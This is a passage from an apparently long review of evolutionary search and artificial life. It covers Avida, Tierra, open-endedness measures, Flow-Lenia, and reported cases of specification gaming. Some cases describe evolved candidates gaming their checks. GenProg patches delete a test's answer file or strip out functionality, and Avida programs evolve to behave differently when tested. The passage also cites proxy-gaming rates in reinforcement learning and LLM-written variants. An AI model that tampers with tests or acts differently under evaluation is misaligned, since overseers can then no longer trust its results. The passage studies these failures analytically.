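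Across the 23 populations, the number of essential instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. These are minimum estimates, because disabling one instruction at a time misses parts that have a backup, which is why a program could seem to need only 17 instructions when the shortest hand-written version had 19. The programs that first performed EQU also differed in their other abilities. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of their parents.

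Avida therefore supports the premise that many different systems score well, but it is a poor example of the premise that few of them are what the designers wanted. The researchers would accept any program that performed EQU, and their test was hard to pass without performing it. Two bits can be paired in only four ways, a pair of 32-bit strings can easily include all four, and one wrong output bit forfeited the reward. Few goals can be tested this thoroughly, and even in Avida, organisms in a different experiment evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

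The rewards for simpler functions allowed the programs to evolve EQU but did not determine how they would perform it. That would have mattered if the designers had wanted one particular mechanism.

### Why evolution levels off

Natural evolution has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Artificial life researchers call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in upper limit on diversity or complexity, but notes that researchers do not fully agree on a definition. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), some definitions require endless novelty and others endless growth in complexity. A system could satisfy the first without the second by producing an endless variety of equally simple things.

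Most artificial systems seem to satisfy neither. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most plateau in complexity. The experiments above suggest several reasons.

Avida rewards only nine functions, and together these rewards multiply a program's speed by 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million. The lineage in the closely studied population performed all nine by step 306, and after that it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

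In Tierra, programs under pressure to be short shrank until no available mutation could shorten them further, at 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. In long runs that favored neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million executed instructions, and Ray had not seen them move beyond that range. Interactions between programs kept creating new ways to succeed, but apparently only up to a limit.

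If the chance of error per instruction is fixed, the number of mutations in each copy also grows roughly in proportion to the program's length. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their dominant programs had grown from about 400 instructions to 700 or more. He suspected that their genomes had "melted", because hardly any offspring were accurate copies.

A very simple self-copier can also crowd out everything else. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran programs for the Intel 8080 processor on one long tape, the self-copiers always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and a more elaborate copying loop never appeared. They also recount that in the 1990s Walter Fontana let mathematical functions act on one another, and the population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so produces another copy of itself when applied to itself. The researchers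 banned this function in some of the experiments, presumably because they had hoped for something more interesting than the best copier.

### How researchers measure it

Without a score, researchers need another way to tell whether evolution is still making progress, and one approach is to measure how long the components of a system last. In *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) track components such as genotypes or, in the fossil record, groups of organisms. A component accumulates "activity" for as long as it persists, on the assumption that useful components last longer than useless ones. They then calculate the diversity of components, the activity of new components, and the average activity accumulated so far.

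To account for components that last by luck, they also run a "shadow" version of the model in which selection is random. A system has unbounded evolutionary activity if it keeps producing significant new components while its accumulated activity grows without levelling off. The fossil record passes this test, but Echo, a well-known computer model of interacting agents, does not.

In response, Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of toy models, the last of which passed the test. Maley called this success "underwhelming" and took it as a sign that the test was missing something, because the models did not resemble the history of life in any interesting way. The same dispute returned twenty years later, when Arend Hintze presented a simple system and claimed that it met every requirement anyone had proposed for open-ended evolution. Taylor (2020) responds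 to Hintze's paper in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. These researchers used their measures as criteria for selecting models, and models that met the criteria were still not what they wanted.

Other measures are based on structure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare how varied the individual bytes in a soup are with how far a compression program can shrink the whole soup. Random bytes score about zero because they cannot be compressed. A soup with many copies of one varied string scores high. This method detects a takeover well but gives little information about how sophisticated the copied program is, because many copies of a meaningless random string would also score high.

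Size is another common stand-in for complexity. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) study *Hash Chemistry*, in which patterns of cells compete on a grid. A hash function assigns each pattern an arbitrary but fixed number, and the pattern with the higher number is copied over the other. Larger patterns come in vastly more varieties, so there is nearly always a higher number to find. They report that the patterns' complexity, measured by the number of cells, grows without bound.

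On much larger grids, however, some runs changed abruptly to what they call "runaway size-dominance". They trace this partly to the program choosing competitors by picking cells at random, which makes a pattern with ten times as many cells ten times as likely to be picked. Patterns can therefore grow because the sampling favors large ones. This gives reason to doubt that size alone measures complexity.

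Other objections are practical. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* points out that some measures make sense only in Avida. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) objects that measures based on neural networks are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity. It proposes comparing a pattern's structure at several scales instead.

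### Flow-Lenia and the Petri-dish automata

Two recent systems raise these questions again in cellular automata. Lenia is a version of the Game of Life in which cells have continuous values instead of being live or empty. It produces many lifelike moving patterns, but different patterns usually need different rules and so cannot exist on the same grid. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) changes Lenia in two ways.

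The first change is that matter can move but cannot appear or disappear. At each step, the rule calculates how attractive every location is, and matter flows towards the more attractive ones unless they are already crowded. Under random settings, most patterns hold together as separate bodies, while in ordinary Lenia most die out or spread everywhere.

The second change is that the moving matter carries some of the rule's parameters with it, as an organism carries its genes. When matter with different parameters arrives in the same cell, one set takes over the whole cell, and the set that came with more matter is more likely to do so. A pattern can therefore grow by converting another pattern's matter to its own kind. Because the total amount of matter is fixed, patterns compete for it without anyone scoring them.

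Plantec and colleagues use evolutionary activity, among other measures, to study what happens next. They acknowledge that this is difficult because no external standard exists for how well adapted a pattern is, and it may be unclear where one individual ends and another begins.

Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, start with Petri-dish neural cellular automata. In these worlds, several small neural networks compete for territory on one grid, and each is trained to occupy as much of it as possible while the competition continues. Left to themselves, the worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or end with one network owning everything. Berdica and colleagues therefore added an evolutionary search over whole worlds:

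1. They run 30 worlds side by side for a short time.
2. They score each world on two kinds of difference. One is how far its statistics, such as each network's share of the territory, are from those in an archive of earlier worlds. The other is how different it looks from the other 29, according to an image-recognition model.
3. Every five rounds, they replace the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter.

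Over 500 rounds, this produced spiral waves, clusters that shot out smaller clusters to colonise distant areas, and moving bodies with stable edges and active interiors. The same automata with their original fixed settings turned to noise, and a random search over the settings found mainly regular cycles. The score has no term for spirals or colonies, so Berdica and colleagues got complex behaviour they had not specified. They did specify that the behaviour should be different, and they warn that the image model, trained on natural images, may bias the search towards what looks different to humans.

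The archive also has a size limit and drops its oldest entries first, so a world could score as new by repeating something the archive no longer contains. To check for structure, Berdica and colleagues calculated an "effective complexity", which is zero for both perfect order and pure noise. It averaged about 0.21 in worlds with seven networks, which they describe as a stable state between order and chaos. Such a state would meet a definition of open-endedness based on novelty, provided the novelty continues, but not one that requires complexity to keep growing.

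## Collected reports of unintended solutions

Researchers who run evolutionary searches have long swapped stories about candidates that scored well in ways nobody wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published the first collection of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call the "greatest hits". They group the stories by the kind of surprise, but grouping the failures by cause is more useful to designers because each cause needs a different remedy.

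### Scores that misstate the aim

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved animated creatures with block bodies and simple neural networks that controlled their joints. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, an early version scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

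Suppose the score measures how far the middle of the body travels in ten seconds. A 20-metre pole that topples over moves its middle 10 metres sideways, an average of one metre per second, which is about the speed of a slow walk. Each small increase in the pole's height raises the score, whereas walking scores little until several joints move in the right order. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

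When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he found that correcting a score can create a new loophole. He first scored the highest point reached by a creature's centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that being tall would no longer help. Some runs now produced a long pole with a few heavy blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. These "jumps" scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them.

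GenProg, a program-repair tool, evolves changes to faulty software and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. One of its creators describes several unwanted repairs in a talk, Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*:

- **A web server.** Attackers could exploit the way the server handled POST requests, which send it data. GenProg removed the POST feature, and the five existing tests still passed. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.
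- **A sorting program.** The tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always output an empty list, which has nothing out of order.
- **A file comparison.** The tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One version deleted that file and output nothing.

Lehman and colleagues report that the last repair deleted the test's answer file, and the test then gave perfect scores to the whole population, although the programs were still broken. Selection could no longer distinguish between candidates. To prevent this, the designers needed to keep candidates from deleting the file; more accurate answers would not have helped.

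In early experiments that evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. Suppose 10 of a program's 20 lines matter. A random change to one line hits an important line half the time. If the program has 200 lines and the same 10 matter, the risk falls to 5%, so its offspring are more likely to keep its score. Selection over several generations therefore favours useless code, although nobody rewarded it and it eventually makes the search extremely slow. This qualifies premise 1, that selection responds only to the score, because even when the score is accurate, selection also responds to how reliably a program's offspring keep a high score.

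### Flaws in the simulated world

Sometimes the score is reasonable but the simulation is wrong. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, the simulator calculated motion in small time steps by Euler's method, which assumes that each part keeps its present speed for the whole step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup>, where *ω* is the rate of oscillation and Δ*t* is the length of the step. The energy grows by 0.01% per step if *ω*Δ*t* is 0.01, but by 25% if it is 0.5. Fast movements therefore create energy from nothing, and the search found creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at impossible speeds.

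Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells:

1. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells.
2. The search produced robots with only a few cells.
3. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered the contact.
4. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells out again, which made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

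In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low forces on the plane and its pilot, but a force too large for the computer to store could be recorded as zero, so some catastrophic landings received perfect scores. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately for a problem he had expected to be hard.

Researchers now plan for the risk of unintended solutions. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated robots in which the researchers verified each component of the robot model before using it.

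### Responses to the testing

Charles Ofria, a co-author of the EQU experiment in Avida, wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that adaptation, he tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

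Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then, in the main population, copied themselves faster than their ancestors. The programs did not need to be aware of being tested for this to evolve, because the system deleted mutants that copied quickly on the test inputs and kept mutants that copied quickly only on other inputs.

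Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but some programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a program that passed were not tested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

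Ofria had added the test to steer the search, but any check that removes candidates becomes part of the selection criterion. At first, his test favoured programs that behaved differently when they were being tested.

The order of the test cases can also give candidates a shortcut. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to eat after a punishment and abstain after a reward. Alternation was a proxy, like redness in the ball-fetching robot example, and the researchers removed it by randomising the order.

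### A chip that distinguishes two tones

Some unexpected solutions do what the designers asked. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this was impossible. It was difficult because a signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle.

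Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and functions of the 100 cells. The population had 50 members, and every test took place on the chip itself. Each candidate circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier scoring method, which registered only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed. Thompson also had to adjust the score so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output would score nothing.

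At generation 220, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,800 it distinguished the tones, but with rapid glitches on one of them. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, but the circuit did worse when he fixed them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The source of the timing was also unclear. Bird and Layzell later described it in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* as a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance (a small, unintended ability to store charge).

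Thompson's evolved circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution, roughly 26 to 36 °C at the chip's case, so Lehman and colleagues overstate its fragility when they write that it worked only at the specific temperature in the laboratory. At 23.5 °C and 43 °C, its output flickered for one of the tones. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. In later tests, the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

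Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the full physics of silicon, so the strange circuit matched his intention. A manufacturer would want a circuit that worked on every chip across a wide range of temperatures. Thompson proposed evolving one by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

### The oscillator that picked up radio waves

Bird and Layzell describe an experiment whose search found both the intended solution and a very different one. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into chips, so he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Because transistors rarely oscillate by chance, he gave the search somewhere to start by rewarding a strong output, even if it was only noise,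 and added a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The test sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

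Unlike Thompson's chip, these circuits did not do the task. The reward Layzell had added to get the search started also let circuits score well without oscillating. Some of the circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings. They stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, though they worked again once the researchers reloaded them.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot evolve a new kind of sensor like this, because its programmers decide in advance what can affect the circuit. Physical experiments do have far more unplanned influences, but the twitching swimmers show that a simulation can also contain effects its programmers never chose.

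### Welcome surprises

Many of the stories in the collection are about solutions that pleased the researchers. In one experiment, digital organisms earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. In another experiment, a search for varied ways to move a six-legged robot found one in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground.

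The most informative case for the counting argument comes from simple robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Each had two wheels and two light sensors. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which turns the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in loops that gradually brought them closer. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the genotype space produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies only a tiny part.

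Spinning, the more numerous kind of solution here, turned up often, as the counting argument assumes, but it was also better. Spinning robots still worked at high speeds, coped with small differences in hardware and were less likely to get stuck in corners. These two facts may be related, since a method that works with many different settings is also likely to work when the hardware varies. The researchers did not require a particular method, so spinning counted as an intended outcome.

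Other stories describe evolved systems that resemble living things. Cheney's soft robots developed opposing groups of muscle and stiff, bone-like supports for long limbs, and some of the robots crawled like inchworms. In Avida, some programs doubled their entire genomes, as organisms sometimes do. These resemblances are only weak evidence against premise 2 (that many different systems score well), because people notice a robot that moves like an inchworm more readily than one that moves like no known animal.

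### Why the stories give no rate

The stories prove that mismatches happen, but we can't tell how common they are without knowing how many searches went as planned. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 projects, 9% of projects produced one, but if they came from 100,000, fewer than 0.1% did. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprises are common, which does not follow, but they also suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur.

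The available reports are biased in both directions. Asking for surprising stories and then choosing the best favours striking cases. Scientific papers, however, usually describe only the final, successful experiment and omit earlier failures. Some of Sims's failures survive in a video of "bloopers" on his web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. Sims wrote, in a line quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, that evolving creatures will "inevitably" discover and exploit any bug in a simulation. This is a useful warning for designers, but nobody can confirm it from the reported cases, because a bug that no search found would not be reported.

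People can also only report the exploits they notice. Feldt saw perfect scores too early, Ofria saw copying rates rise when they should have stayed level, and Krcah saw a tenfold improvement. An exploit that produced an ordinary-looking score could easily go unnoticed. Most of the stories end with a successful fix, which may make fixing seem easier than it is. In one exception, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

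Retelling can also change the details. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Layzell's team removed the capacitors to force a non-obvious solution, but Bird and Layzell say the reason was that capacitors were difficult and expensive to use.

### A count from program repair

GenProg's record gives a rough rate for one kind of evolutionary search. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined its published repairs, or patches, for 105 software defects:

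| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Reported as repaired | 55 |
| At least one patch gave correct outputs on the existing tests | 18 |
| At least one patch was actually correct | 2 |

The other 37 reported repairs were due to errors in the software that checked the patches. Some checks tested only whether the program exited normally, not whether its output was correct.

If we use the tests as the designers meant them to work and count by defect, the probability that a passing outcome was intended was 2 out of 18, or about 11%. The unwanted patches were also much alike. Of the 110 patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality. Deletion is a simple change that a search can easily find, and it passes whenever the tests do not cover what it removes.

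Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. One likely reason is that most of the correct repairs were not in its search space. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Another likely reason is that most defects had just one failing test, so a candidate's score could not improve gradually on the way to a repair.

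The figure of 11% applies to one tool and one set of defects, 36 of which were deliberate changes to the software rather than bugs. It also depends on a strict definition of a correct repair. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, gives the example of a patch that removed a faulty loop and limited a program to 127 kinds of request tag. The human repair had no such limit, but the program defines only 30 tags, so the two repairs behaved identically in practice. Le Goues and colleagues also argue that deleting a feature can be acceptable if it stops a serious attack when no engineer is available. Still, Qi and colleagues built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg.

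### What a proper count requires

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, lists what a credible rate of such failures should specify. Most of the list applies equally well to evolutionary search:

- what counts as one case, such as a run, a candidate or a task
- whether candidates had access to the tests or the scoring code
- how many independent runs there were
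- how the researchers decided that something was an exploit
- whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

For evolutionary search, designers should also write down their intention before the first run and inspect a random sample of the winners as well as the suspicious ones. The experiments on majority classification came close to this, because the researchers sorted all 300 runs by method. Layzell's experiment had a success rate of 10 out of 20, but Bird and Layzell do not say how many runs produced radios.

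*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports exploits in 21.3% of 2,156 expert-examined episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The rate ranged from 16.2% in simulated physics tasks to 28.7% in Atari games, so the overall figure depends on the mix of tasks. A comparable count across many tasks still seems to be missing for evolutionary search. This includes searches in which language models write the variants, where exploits are a frequent problem according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

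## Experiments on steering an evolutionary search

Researchers can test whether steering makes an intended outcome likely by keeping the task fixed, changing how they guide the search, and counting the successes. The Avida experiments with staged rewards and Wolfram's experiments with selection under perturbation were comparisons of this kind.

Some steering methods add information about the goal, for example through a test that unwanted candidates fail. Others only widen the search, for example by keeping unusual candidates that score badly. Widening helps when a search would otherwise get stuck before finding a good candidate, but it doesn't help select an intended candidate over an unintended one with the same score. A search for a ball-fetching robot could try ten times as many designs and still not favour a robot that recognises balls over one that pushes anything red.

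### When the score leads the wrong way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

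They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacles, four more detect the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns the readings into movement. A method called NEAT evolves the network, starting small and adding nodes and connections by mutation. In the ordinary version of the search, a robot scores higher the closer it is to the goal when time runs out. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the way out leads through places with much lower scores.

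In the second version, called novelty search, closeness to the goal plays no part in selection. A robot's score is its average distance from the *k* most similar earlier results:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Here *x* is the place where the robot stopped, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> are the nearest places where other robots stopped. These robots come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were novel when they first appeared. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it can end the run when one does. A third version selected robots at random.

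| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, following the score was no better than selecting at random. Even in the medium maze, it took an average of 56,334 trials, about three times the 18,274 that novelty search took.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, with a best of 13.7, while a search that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres, with a best of 6.8. This comparison is less even, because novelty search used the robot's position at every second and the distance score used only its final position.

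### What novelty search needs to know

The designer of a novelty search still has to decide what counts as a new behaviour. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, which makes sense if you know that the goal is a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite corners can be equally far from the goal, so the search could treat a useful new position as an old one.

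The amount of detail recorded about each robot mattered much less. Novelty search still worked when the program recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot ended in, although it took about three times as long. It also worked when the program recorded 200 positions along each robot's path, with no significant delay.

The maze's outer walls mattered more. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the ordinary search solved it in 2 of 100. Outside the maze, robots could reach endless new places to stop without any skill at navigating it. A wider search can therefore fail because there are too many irrelevant things to find.

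The experiments show that novelty search can get past dead ends. They do not test whether it finds candidates that succeed for the intended reason, because in both tasks the researchers would have accepted any robot that reached the goal or walked far, whatever its method.

### Pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a complete picture of the intended outcome helps an evolutionary search reach it. They used images from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016.

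Picbreeder used interactive evolution, in which people do the selecting. Secretan, Beato and colleagues recommend this approach in *Picbreeder* for goals that are subjective or hard to express as a score. A user chose favourites from a set of 15 images, and the program produced variations on them. Users could publish the results for others to evolve further. A small network generated each image by calculating each pixel's brightness from its coordinates.

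Woolley and Stanley took six images from the site and tried to evolve them again with the same software. They selected candidates by a score for how closely each one matched the target, instead of by a person's choices. They also increased the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
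| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

At 15 images per generation, the users whose choices led to the skull saw about 1,100 images, while each failed attempt to reproduce it went through 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so they scored low on resemblance to a skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would work even less well, because it would give these ancestors even lower scores. This is plausible, but they did not try another measure.

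The comparison is also unfair to the automated search because nobody on Picbreeder had set out to make that skull. Woolley and Stanley picked it afterwards from a large collection, and they write that re-evolving it by hand would be virtually impossible too. Free exploration was good at finding interesting pictures. That matches a broad intention, as the parasites in Tierra did, but it would not help someone who wanted a particular skull.

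Other kinds of information about the goal worked better than the picture alone. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simple pattern and left only the strengths of its five connections to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, and the median time fell from 965 generations to 135. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, cite later work in which keeping a more varied set of candidates made it easier to reproduce Picbreeder images. They also report that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error, works well if the structure is fixed beforehand. The failures therefore show only that a description of the goal may give little information about how to reach it, not that targets are useless.

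Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the original. The original crescent came from a network with 7 functions and 7 connections, while the re-evolved versions averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections. Woolley and Stanley think this happened because the score rewarded small local improvements, each of which added a little more structure. The difference would not matter to a designer who only wanted the picture, but it might matter if the designer wanted to keep evolving it.

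### Tests that evolve with the candidates

A score can also become uninformative because the tests are too easy. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, ran into this problem while looking for a short sorting network for 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. For example, you can sort any three numbers by comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again.

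After a few generations, nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished between them. Hillis therefore evolved a second population, made up of groups of 10 to 20 test cases. Each group's score was the number of its cases that the network at the same position on a grid got wrong. As networks with a common weakness spread, so did the tests that exposed it.

The best network from the original search needed 65 comparisons, the best one evolved against tests that also evolved needed 61, and the best human design needed 60. But Hillis had started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share, so people had supplied about half the solution. He reports that evolving the tests gave consistently better results, but he does not give the number of runs or their success rate.

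Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, give those numbers for the majority task, in which a cellular automaton must decide whether a ring of 149 cells contains more 1s or more 0s. They ran each version 100 times and counted the runs that found a rule of the sophisticated kind, which compares whole regions using moving boundaries.

| Source of the test rings | Runs that found such a rule |
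|---|---|
| New random rings, with shares of 1s spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 2 of 100 |
| Rings that evolve | 86 of 100 |
| Rings with an evolving share of 1s, arranged at random | 23 of 100 |

The improvement came largely from rings that worked as traps. Most unsuccessful runs had settled on rules that expand long blocks of one symbol. When such rules were common, rings evolved that had mostly 0s but also a long block of 1s, or the reverse. The block-expanding rules got these rings wrong, which gave the region-comparing rules an advantage. In the third version the program arranged the symbols at random, so traps could not accumulate, and the success rate fell to 23%. Every version tested each rule on nine rings per generation, so the improvement did not come from more testing.

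This strongly supports the claim that steering can make an intended result likely. The researchers changed only where the tests came from, and the success rate rose from 2% to 86%. They did not have to predict that block length would become a proxy for the majority, because the evolving rings exposed that weakness. However, the method required a correct answer for every possible ring, which is easy to get by counting.

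The same method might work for the ball-fetching robot if the tests could vary the objects' colours and someone could specify which object the robot should fetch.

Evolving the tests added information about the goal and also kept several kinds of rule in the population at once. Pagie and Mitchell could not tell whether this variety contributed to the success, so the 86% cannot be attributed to the extra information alone.

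The best region-comparing rules that evolved against traps did worse on ordinary difficult rings, classifying an average of 76% correctly, compared with 80% for those from the third version. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the traps were so unusual that adapting to them made the rules worse at classifying more typical cases.

In earlier experiments with evolving rings, the populations had often cycled. When most rings had a majority of 0s, rules that always answered 0 did well. Rings with a majority of 1s then spread, followed by rules that always answered 1, and the cycle repeated. Pagie and Mitchell placed the rules and the rings on a grid, so that different kinds could survive in different areas. When a rule misclassified a ring, they gave the ring more credit if its majority was clear. The designers no longer had to write every test, but they had to design a good way to score the tests.

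### A map of candidates to choose from

Designers can also postpone part of the decision until they see what the search has found. In quality-diversity search, the program looks for many good candidates of different kinds. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The designers choose a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features they care about, such as its height and weight. Each combination of features gets a cell on a map, and the search then works as follows:

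1. It creates some random robots, measures them and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. If two robots belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
2. It picks a robot from the map at random and makes an altered copy.
3. It measures the copy and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or the copy is faster than the robot already there, the copy takes the place.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it runs out of time or the map is good enough.

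A slow, tall robot never has to compete with a fast, short one, so its descendants have time to improve. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which a single search across all the cells produced better candidates in each cell than a separate search for each one. The best candidate for one cell may descend from a candidate in a distant cell, much as the skull descended from a crescent. Mouret and Clune also found that their method often produced a better overall winner than standard searches, although they call their data preliminary. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), maps of this kind have become a core component of searches in which language models write the variants.

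When people pick from the finished map, they add information that the score lacked. Choosing one candidate from 100 can add up to 6.6 bits, the amount missing from the earlier example of 10 intended outcomes among 1,000. This only works if the intended candidate is on the map and people recognise it.

If the map shows only height and weight, a robot that recognises balls and one of the same size that pushes red objects belong in the same cell. If they also have the same score, the search keeps the one it found first. A designer could prevent this by adding the robot's response to a blue ball as another feature, but would first have to suspect that colour mattered. Extra features also require more computation because there are more cells to fill. With ten levels for each feature, two features need 100 cells and three need 1,000.

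### Describing the result in words

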